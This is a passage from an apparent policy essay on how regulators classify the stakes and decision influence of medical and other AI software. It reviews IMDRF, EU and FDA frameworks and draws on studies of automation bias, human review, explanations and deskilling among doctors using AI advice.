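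Expected harm is the same in both cases if each error does equal damage, but the rare disaster is probably worse. Hospitals may not cope with so many injured patients at once, and a second opinion is little use if the second doctor consults the same program. But one update can repair every copy. Insulet released a fix a month after it began its recall, and two weeks later it blocked the app for anyone who had not installed the fix. Where that isn't possible, correlated error is a good reason to rate a widely used product as higher stakes.

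Two of the definitions in N12 refer to irreversible consequences, but they mean consequences of the disease. A regulator also needs to know whether anyone can undo the software's mistake, which depends partly on someone finding it. In the 2025 supplement, IMDRF analysed a program that looks for prediabetes in health records and shows clinicians only the patients above a threshold. IMDRF considered irreversible harm unlikely, but recognized that patients below the threshold might miss out on care and suffer for it much later. Although a wrong score is easy to correct, the correction would not make up for years of missed treatment.

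Another factor in the supplement is whether the software is a single point of failure. IMDRF's example is a program that relieves pain. The risk could be higher for patients who cannot take other pain relief than for those who use the program alongside medication, even though the program does the same thing for both. Stakes therefore depend on what else is available to the person and not only on the disease.

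### Money, liberty and opportunity

Outside medicine, a regulator has to compare different kinds of loss, such as a refused loan, a night in a cell or a lost university place. The most direct approach is to put them all on one scale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* does this with a questionnaire that is mandatory for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. It has 65 risk questions on areas including rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and the total score determines which of four impact levels applies.

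The total depends heavily on a judgment about how much each type of question should count. Questions about impact carry at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". A system with no points for impact and the maximum everywhere else would score 69% and reach Level III, "high impact". Real systems are unlikely to score at these extremes, but the level clearly doesn't measure severity alone. Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest score when they don't know an answer, which gives them an incentive not to find out.

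The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat previously described the levels in terms of duration and reversibility, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". These criteria apply to any kind of loss, so nobody has to put a dollar value on liberty. But they are not enough on their own, because they could rank a trivial permanent loss, such as a ten-dollar fee that is never refunded, above a brief but grave one, such as a wrongful night in a cell.

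A better method would be to rate each kind of loss on its own scale and use the highest rating as the overall level of stakes. Regulators would still have to decide whether losing a home is as bad as a month in jail, but they would make a few such comparisons openly instead of leaving them implicit in a total score.

### Ranking severity or listing domains

The alternative is to list the uses that count as high stakes, as general AI laws often do for consequential decisions. The EU's AI Act has eight protected areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only specific uses within those areas are high-risk, and the list is exhaustive. A fixed list keeps developers, who have an interest in the answer, from judging severity themselves,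 and it makes the classification easier to predict.

But a list can treat people who face the same loss differently. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, but the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude the assessment of a business owner who backs a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner could still lose a home if the loan fails. A list can also group different losses together, as the credit entry does by not distinguishing a small loan from a mortgage. And the list omits programs that tell retirees where to invest their life savings.

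Lawmakers still have to rank severity when they write or amend such a list. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, the Commission may add a use that poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It must consider how widely people use the system, how many it could affect, how vulnerable they are, whether they can opt out and whether the outcome is easy to reverse. These factors cover most of what N12's levels omit. But harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so a benefit wrongly withheld for a week counts the same as a permanent injury on that criterion. The Commission also can't add uses outside the eight existing areas, however severe the harm.

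Ranking by severity handles new uses better than a list does, because nobody has to foresee them, but the results depend on who does the rating. Outside medicine, it is better to start with a list and use severity to separate the cases within it. A decision on a mortgage could then carry heavier duties than one on a small loan. The law would also need a general clause for unlisted uses that could make someone lose their life, liberty, home or savings.

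## What it means for an output to drive a decision

A list of high-stakes uses cannot separate a program that files mortgage applications from one that rejects them. Both contribute to the same decision, but they differ in influence. The medical matrix rates influence on three levels, and its middle level, "drives clinical management", runs together four different things:

- Declared influence is what the developer claims, and a regulator can read it on the label.
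- Actual influence is what the output changes in practice. Measuring it takes an experiment or good records of use.
- Share of the evidence is how much of the information behind a decision comes from the output. A regulator can estimate it in advance by finding out what else the decision-maker will see.
- Autonomy is whether the output takes effect without a person's approval. It depends on how the developer and the user arrange the work.

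Expected harm depends on actual influence, but regulators can seldom measure that before release. They therefore use the other three as proxies, each of which can be misleading.

### How the four come apart

A researcher can measure an output's actual influence by changing the output while keeping the case the same. Suppose doctors order a biopsy for 90 of 100 patients when a program answers "malignant", and for 20 of the same 100 when it answers "benign". The program's answer then determines whether at least 70 of them get a biopsy. The rate at which doctors agree with the program is a poorer measure, because they might have reached the same view without it.

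An output can have far less influence on decisions than declared. IMDRF's 2025 supplement, N81, asks developers to consider notification fatigue, in which users grow desensitized to alerts. An alarm for a failing heart is meant to bring a nurse at once, but on a ward where it sounds all night, staff may not respond. An output can also have more influence than declared, as when its label describes it as background information but busy staff simply follow it.

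A small share of the evidence can still settle a decision. Suppose a clinic orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer reaches 10%. If the other evidence puts a patient's chance at 9% and a program's output raises it to 11%, the output leads the clinic to order the biopsy. For a patient already at 60%, the same small increase would not change the decision.

Autonomy is also a poor measure of how far outputs drive decisions. If an official approves every recommendation without reading it, the system is formally non-autonomous but determines every decision. How often reviewers do this is a question for experiments. Software that automatically books a follow-up visit every patient gets anyway is fully autonomous but has almost no influence.

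### Two programs for skin lesions

N12's two skin-lesion programs are a good test of what "drive" means, because IMDRF described the stakes for both in nearly the same way. The condition may be life-threatening, need treatment and be urgent. The first program, in Category IV, identifies a lesion as malignant or benign. The second, in Category III, provides pictures and growth data to supplement a healthcare provider's other information.

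Besides the wording, the main difference is that the first program gives a verdict, while the second gives material, such as a series of photographs, that the doctor still has to interpret. A doctor who reads "benign" can stop there. The program's output may also make up a different share of the evidence, since only the second description mentions other information, although a doctor using the first program would presumably look at the lesion too. The descriptions don't suggest a difference in autonomy, since neither program removes a lesion. A "malignant" verdict and an alarming growth chart could well lead to the same biopsy. The outcomes differ most when the first program wrongly answers "benign", because the patient may then go home without a biopsy.

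This difference is real, but either developer could easily erase it. If the second developer added a note to the chart that lesions growing this fast are usually malignant, the program would give the doctor a verdict but still "supplement" other information. The first developer could keep its code and describe the verdict as an aid to the doctor's own diagnosis, which would arguably bring the program down to Category III.

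The lower boundary is just as unclear. IMDRF said that the second program aids diagnosis "by aggregating relevant information", but N12 uses almost the same phrase to define software that only informs. On that reading, the program belongs in Category II. A regulator would do better to check whether the screen the doctor sees contains a conclusion than to rely on the verb in the developer's statement.

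### Six features in place of one axis

In N81, IMDRF broke influence into more specific features. It did not present them as a new scale, and some of them also matter for other aspects of risk. The last column of this table shows which kind of influence each feature mainly helps a regulator judge.

| Feature | IMDRF's options | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early, midway or late in the healthcare task | Actual influence |
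| Role | Adds to current practice or replaces some or all of it; may depend on or feed other steps | Share of the evidence |
| Output type | Clinical interpretation or intervention; workflow recommendation; data | Declared influence |
| Degree of autonomy | Autonomous; conditionally autonomous; supervised; non-autonomous | Autonomy |
| Explainability | Logic and output explained, partly explained or unexplained | Actual influence of errors |
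| Destination | A person or another medical device | Autonomy |

The four levels of autonomy are more useful than a division between software that acts and software that advises. A user considers a non-autonomous output and then decides. A supervised output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene or stop the device. A conditionally autonomous output takes effect on its own in some cases and goes to a person in others. An autonomous output affects the next clinical action or decision without user intervention.

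Separating the features also prevents mistakes. IMDRF's examples of late outputs include a second check on a diagnosis and software that automatically sets a patient's background insulin from a glucose monitor. Both come close to the final action, but a person makes the decision only in the first case. Output type can also understate an output's influence. IMDRF counts a de-noised image as data, but if the program smoothed away a small tumour, the radiologist would not see it in the image.

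Explainability matters because a user who can follow the reasoning is more likely to reject a bad output. IMDRF's example of full explanation is a decision tree that shows how each input led to the result. Its example of partial explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the answer. An explanation helps only if the user has time to read it, so N81 includes a question for developers about whether the user has that time.

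IMDRF presented N81 as a way to discuss how regulators might reach a category "without prescribing a single 'correct' and universal category" for any device, and it did not turn the features back into a rating. Its reasons were that the features depend on each other and may carry unequal weight, that countries have different legal obligations, and that users in different places may take in the same information differently. This is sensible for a forum that cannot make law. But N81 gives developers a longer description without telling them which duties apply, and two regulators who agree on every feature could still choose different categories.

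The description also comes from the developer. N81 therefore makes declared influence more detailed and draws attention to factors that affect actual influence, but it does not require anyone to measure what users do.

### Influence as a share of the evidence

American drug regulators have proposed a definition that depends less on verbs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It leaves out AI used to discover drugs. A company first states the question it wants to answer, then the model's "context of use", meaning the model's role and whatever other evidence will help answer the question. It then rates the model's risk by combining two factors:

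- Model influence is the contribution of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question.
- Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the answer is wrong.

The rating affects how much the company has to show. The FDA may ask for minimal information about some low-risk models. For high-risk models, it may ask for full details of the model, its data and its testing, and expect stricter performance criteria.

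One of the FDA's examples concerns Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model alone will determine who stays, so model influence is high. Decision consequence is also high, because a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model is therefore high-risk.

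In the second example, a system uses images to check the fill volume of each vial of Drug B, an injectable. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. The FDA concluded that this made model influence low and the overall risk medium.

That conclusion depends on what kind of fault the system misses. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials, the manufacturer measures 50, and the system wrongly passes 20 underfilled ones. The chance that the sample contains any of the 20 is about 10%. If a blocked nozzle had underfilled a fifth of the batch, the sample would almost certainly reveal it. The sample is much stronger evidence about the batch than about any single vial, and the model's output may decide whether a vial outside the sample is released. However, the manufacturer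 might have released those 20 vials without the model too.

Adding evidence is a legitimate way to lower an output's influence on a decision if the new evidence is independent. The company testing Drug A could add a second model trained on the same earlier trials and argue that the first was no longer the sole determinant. But if both models overlooked the same kind of patient, adding the second would not make participants any safer.

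The FDA took the main concepts from ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for physics-based models of medical devices, such as simulations of blood flow. V&V stands for verification and validation, which mean checking that a computer model solves its equations correctly and that it matches reality. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, the more a company relies on a model as evidence about a device, the more credible the model should be. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains that engineers use the resulting risk rating to set credibility goals for each activity, which determine how rigorous the checks must be.

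Artificial heart valves show that a simulation's influence on a decision is separate from the consequences of a wrong answer. According to *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a simulation may fully replace the bench test of whether a valve opens wide enough for blood to pass. Engineers combine simulations with experiments to assess whether a valve could cause clots or damage blood cells, so the simulation has less influence on that assessment. A company cannot make a wrong answer less serious by giving its simulation a smaller role.

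The FDA had apparently not finalized the guidance by late October 2026. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the document as a draft, and the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the additions from early September to 20 October. The comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). In January 2026, the FDA issued ten shared principles with the European Medicines Agency (FDA, 2026). But Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had left the pace of its AI work uncertain. Even a final version of the guidance would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

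Measuring an output's share of the evidence works for drug applications because the company has to list its evidence for a reviewer. It is harder on a hospital ward, where nobody lists what a doctor considered, and a doctor may have ten test results available but look at only two. IMDRF dropped the similar "sole determinant" test from its draft matrix, but it is still worth asking whether the person acting on an output will have any other information.

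### When a normal result means nobody looks

Suppose a triage program examines 1,000 chest scans. It files 900 as normal and sends 100 to a radiologist. Nine of the 900 patients have a disease that the program missed, and 40 of the 100 are false alarms. The radiologist might correct 36 of the false alarms, but cannot correct any of the nine misses without seeing those scans.

N81's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings by itself and triggers a clinician's review of abnormal ones. The program has more influence when it labels a finding normal, because that label settles the case with no other evidence. A developer could still truthfully claim that a doctor reviews every suspicious case.

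N12 puts triage at the middle level, so this program would be in Category III if the situation were critical. A program that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads all 1,000 scans would be in the same category, though its errors can at worst cause a delay. The first program in effect diagnoses 900 people as healthy, so it should be in Category IV. Regulators could correct this by rating the influence of each possible answer separately and using the highest rating. N12 already does something similar for software with several uses.

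The rating also depends on what would happen without the software, and IMDRF's prediabetes example is inconsistent about this. At one point N81 describes identifying these patients as a task that clinicians would not otherwise perform, in which case patients below the program's threshold lose nothing. Elsewhere it describes the program as replacing a clinician's manual review of the record, in which case those patients lose a check they used to get. The same code would have much more influence over their care where it replaces a review than where there was none. A developer should therefore have to state which practice the product replaces, and a hospital that uses it differently should have to reassess it.

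### Rankings and defaults

A ranked list can determine who gets rejected without recommending anything. Suppose a program ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The ranking alone has eliminated the other 380 people, even though the recruiter chooses among the 20 and the developer can fairly describe the list as information. The same list may have little influence on a recruiter who reads all 400 applications.

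The cutoff therefore depends on how much time the user has, which the developer does not control and which need not appear on the label. The cutoff also makes influence uneven across the list. A tiny scoring error could swap the applicants in places 20 and 21 and leave one of them with no chance of getting the job, while a much larger error between places 200 and 300 would change nothing. A regulator should ask how far down the list people will read and test accuracy around that point, because an average over all 400 applicants could hide errors there.

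A default is an option that applies unless someone changes it. Suppose a hospital's prescribing screen fills in a dose and the doctor presses a button to accept it. On N81's scale this is non-autonomous, because a person considers the dose and makes the decision. If the system instead sent the order after ten minutes unless the doctor objected, it would be supervised. A doctor too busy to look at the dose would give the patient the same one under either design, though the button at least requires someone to be there. The faulty Omnipod insulin app had a confirmation step, and users could still confirm a dose many times too large without noticing.

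A default can also influence a decision while adding almost no evidence. A screen that shows the same standard dose for every patient gives the doctor no information about any particular patient, but it could still change many prescriptions because accepting a number takes less effort than working one out. A hospital could measure this effect before wide release by giving some doctors a filled-in box and others an empty one.

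### A fact the summary leaves out

Suppose an AI program condenses a 300-page medical record into one page and omits an allergy to penicillin. Every sentence on the page is true. The program makes no diagnosis and recommends no treatment, so N12 would probably class it as software that only informs. But the doctor reads the page, sees no allergy and prescribes penicillin.

The doctor did all the reasoning, but nearly all the evidence came from the summary. An omission is also harder to catch than a false statement. The doctor could check the summary's statements if each sentence linked to the original record, but finding a missing fact would mean reading the record itself, which the summary was meant to avoid.

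IMDRF came closer to recognizing this danger in N81 than in N12. It suggested that developers count a loss of effectiveness as a kind of harm, and listed "inadequate, incorrect, or absent data" among the causes. Under that approach, the summary's influence depends on what it replaces. An omission does little damage if the doctor still reads the record, but a summary that takes the record's place limits what the doctor can know, and a regulator should rate it at least as high as software that makes a recommendation. The right test is whether doctors make the same decisions from the summary as from the full record, because checking the accuracy of each sentence would not reveal that the allergy was left out.

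### A score that feeds another model

Some outputs go to another model and never reach a person. *On the Sensitivity Analysis of Porous Finite Element Models* describes a model that estimates how a stroke changes blood flow through the brain's smallest vessels. One of its outputs goes to a second model, which estimates the volume of dead tissue. A statistical module then uses that volume to predict how well the patient will function. The aim of the whole system is to find the best available treatment.

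Under N12, each medical program in such a chain would keep its own category. The developer of the first model could say it only calculates blood flow, which sounds like informing. The stroke researchers applied ASME V&V 40 and rated the consequence high because of the treatment decision at the end of the chain. This approach is better because the patient suffers the same harm whichever model made the mistake.

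Influence changes along the chain. Suppose half of the first model's errors noticeably alter the estimate of dead tissue, and 40% of those altered estimates change the treatment. Then 20% of the first model's errors change the treatment. If the statistical module also uses the patient's age and other facts, as it does in the stroke project, some errors may have less effect on its output. But if the score goes to five programs, a single error could affect five decisions.

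Chains of models have an advantage for a regulator because engineers can measure the first score's actual influence on the later models before release, by changing the score thousands of times and recording what those models do. They cannot do this as easily with doctors, who get tired, learn and behave differently when watched. But the first developer has to know which models will use the score. If it sells the score to anyone who wants it, the test has to wait until a buyer connects the score to another model.

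## Whether human review reduces an output's influence

Doctors are harder to test than a chain of models, but researchers have tested them by giving them wrong advice and recording what they decide. The results matter for the matrix because it ranks a program that drives or informs care below one that diagnoses, partly on the grounds that somebody will weigh the program's output and catch some of its errors. The lower rank is fair if reviewers catch most errors, but if they catch few, an error is almost as likely to change the patient's care as it would be with no reviewer.

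### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw unmodified recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

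Only half the cases contained errors, so if the whole gap arose in those cases, it was about 28 points there. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it measures actual influence but not whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make this comparison and found that incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

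In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then answered each question again after seeing an answer and its sources from CORA, a language model system that looks up medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Doctors had started with the right answer in 48 of these, and they kept it 31 times and gave it up 17 times. In the other 44 they had started with a wrong answer, and none of those ended in a right one. Review therefore led to a correct answer after only a third of CORA's errors. But just 17 of the 92 errors (18%) turned a right answer into a wrong one, because doctors would have got many of these questions wrong anyway. That 18% approximates the middle term in the formula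 for expected harm, the chance that an error changes the action. The figure comes from quiz questions with no patient involved, and doctors who have just committed to an answer may defend it more than they would on a ward.

Some reviewers catch many of a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of responses from a model called AMIE. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified them, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex, and the 6.5% figure excludes any that nobody noticed.

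The best-known earlier experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, was on automation bias in mammography. As Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and they were wrong far more often than those from products in clinical use.

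Two later studies of breast screening had different results. In the first, ten British readers examined 60 screenings with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. But in a Swedish randomized trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI support.

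These results are compatible because radiologists who usually follow wrong advice can still find more cancers if the advice is rarely wrong. The Swedish result is a good reason to use the software, but it isn't evidence that readers catch its errors, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as a reason to rate the software's influence as low.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

Doctors also reject advice they should take. In 171 decisions in the CORA study, the doctor began with a wrong answer and CORA offered the right one. The final answer was still wrong in 61 of them.

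In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 American doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. The difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial had only six cases and did not test why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

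The pattern has persisted with better models. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American generalists six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Every doctor handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked, in varying order. AI access improved their plans, but assisted doctors still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Had they added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did, so the doctors' plans and the model's evidently each included useful steps that the other lacked.

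The same study tested the models alone and found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of their severe errors. This is a serious problem for human review because a doctor is less likely to notice an omission, such as the allergy left out of a summary, than an incorrect statement.

People are sometimes right to ignore a model's advice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Independent researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

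Human review can thus reduce the influence of good outputs as well as bad ones. A regulator who requires a doctor to approve a highly accurate program's outputs may reduce their influence and leave patients worse off. Scores on written cases don't measure patients' health directly, so they can't show how often this happens, but they are enough to reject the idea that less influence is always safer.

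### Explanations as a safeguard

Developers often explain AI outputs so that users can spot errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts an early test in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians written cases with recommendations from systematically biased AI models. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Language models can produce explanations in words, which might be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups that all assessed the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were more accurate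 than the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points, while the other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

But the reasoning did not obviously help radiologists reject errors. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they matched the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. With the list, they matched its top diagnosis 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain answer). Among only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

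*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a model often left doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases unchanged or made them worse. Showing the doctors the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect.

Citations may even make errors more persuasive. When CORA contradicted a doctor's right answer, doctors kept that answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited texts supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and some questions may have been more confusing, so this is weak evidence that citations caused the difference. But doctors often thought a source supported a wrong answer, which no source could truly have done.

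A developer should get credit for explainability, one of IMDRF's six features, only after showing that users catch more errors with the explanation than without it.

### Experience, order, time and blame

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong outputs, but not by enough to rely on. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may explain why AI has done well in cancer screening, because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis may take as much work as making one. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly.

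The order in which people see advice has mattered less than one might expect. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors use a customized GPT-4 either before or after giving their own opinion. The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, doctors did significantly better when the AI went first. Because the system was usually right, the trial provides little evidence about which order protects people from bad advice.

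Going second also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% when the AI did. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should have the doctor and the AI both finish before either sees the other's analysis.

There is less evidence on time and workload. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case, which is generous for a busy ward, and the researchers did not vary the limit. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when asking cost them less. Overworked doctors might also rely on AI more, because they lack the time to think a case through.

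Doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. Fear of blame might therefore make them check the software's output more carefully, or make them agree with it because agreement is easier to defend. Studies that use written cases cannot show which happens, because participants face no consequences for a mistake. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

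The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. Adding a senior colleague's approval may therefore do little to reduce an output's influence if the colleague's opinion is just as persuasive.

### Skill loss after routine use

Reviewers may get worse at catching errors if they get used to having help. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, summarized by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations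 and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and adjustment may not fully remove the differences between the two groups of patients. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed. *Brainrot* (2026) takes the study to show that continuous exposure to AI substantially reduced doctors' abilities, but this design cannot establish that.

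A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before using AI and 30.0% afterwards. The detection rate did not change significantly for either experienced or inexperienced doctors, but some of the inexperienced ones performed few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

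Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had become less vigilant without losing their skill. That would still matter to a hospital that relies on its doctors to notice what the software misses, because those doctors use the software every day.

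People still learning a skill may be at greater risk. *Brainrot* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A future reviewer who relies on AI while learning may never acquire the skill the job requires. Even then, the product's category under N12 would not change.

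### Why a low override rate proves little

The easiest measure of influence is the override rate, which is how often users reject a recommendation. Sánchez proposes studying it as a safety indicator, along with audits of how well doctors work without AI. By itself, a low rate can mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. The invented hospitals below each receive 1,000 recommendations. Every recommendation is a yes or a no, so rejecting a wrong one always produces the right decision.

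| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors reject | 36 | 5 |
| Right recommendations that doctors reject | 4 | 35 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong final decisions | 8 | 150 |

Doctors at Hospital A catch 90% of the errors, while those at Hospital B catch about 4%. Hospital B's doctors would have made only 120 wrong decisions if they had accepted every output. A regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell the hospitals apart.

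Planting errors would show the difference between the two hospitals. If each added 50 deliberately wrong recommendations, doctors at Hospital A would reject about 45 and doctors at Hospital B about two. A hospital can do this safely with old cases, or with live ones if the system reveals each planted error before anyone acts on it.

The share of planted errors needs to be realistic. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial contained errors, as did 12 of the last 40 in the mammography experiment. Users may become suspicious when errors are that common, and may stop checking when only one case in a hundred contains one. Testing 50 errors at a rate of 1% takes 5,000 cases, which is expensive but feasible for a widely used product. A developer who wants a lower tier because a person reviews the output should have to run such a test before release, with typical users and a normal workload.

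### Withholding advice at random

Seeded errors show whether people catch mistakes, but not what they would have decided alone. To find that out, a hospital or court can run the software on every case and hide its recommendation in a random selection. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites a field experiment of this kind by Imai and colleagues, in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial and had an algorithm's help in only some cases, chosen at random.

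The simplest analysis compares the two release rates, but equal rates would not prove that the algorithm had no influence. The algorithm might have led the judge to release ten more defendants it rated low-risk and detain ten more it rated high-risk. Because the software also records the recommendations it hides, researchers can detect both shifts by comparing release rates separately for each type of recommendation. An experiment with one judge is still weak evidence of how other judges would respond.

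Influence can also change as people get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed this. They define four effects, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose people who have never had the tool make the right decision 70% of the time. This rises to 80% when they first use it and settles at 74% after months of use. If they then lose the tool, it falls to 65%.

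- The immediate effect is 80 − 70, a gain of 10 points.
- The habituation effect is 74 − 80, a loss of 6 points.
- The global effect is 74 − 70, a gain of 4 points, and always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect is 65 − 70, a loss of 5 points.

A short trial would show a gain of 10 points and miss the decline. Occasionally hiding advice from practised users would also mislead. It would compare 74% with advice to 65% without and suggest a gain of 9 points, more than double the real long-run benefit, partly because using the tool had made people worse without it.

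Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. This design needs more participants for the same precision. Their method also assumes that decisions are yes-or-no and that the software doesn't change during the trial. These assumptions exclude many language models, although the same effects can occur with them.

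Withholding a tool's advice becomes harder to justify once the tool has proved useful, because patients in the comparison group may get worse care. Before then, a large hospital group could measure the tool's influence on decisions by installing it at its sites in random order. This wouldn't delay the rollout, since such groups rarely install software everywhere on the same day.

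## How medical regulators have used the matrix

Trials like these take months and need a product already in use. A regulator deciding whether new software needs review often has little more than the developer's description, which is all the matrix requires. The FDA built a draft policy around the matrix in 2019, then dropped it from the final version in 2022. The European Union still uses it, in guidance that assigns a legal class to each of the matrix's nine cells.

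### The American exemption for decision support

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took five kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. One of them is clinical decision support. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that a software function qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

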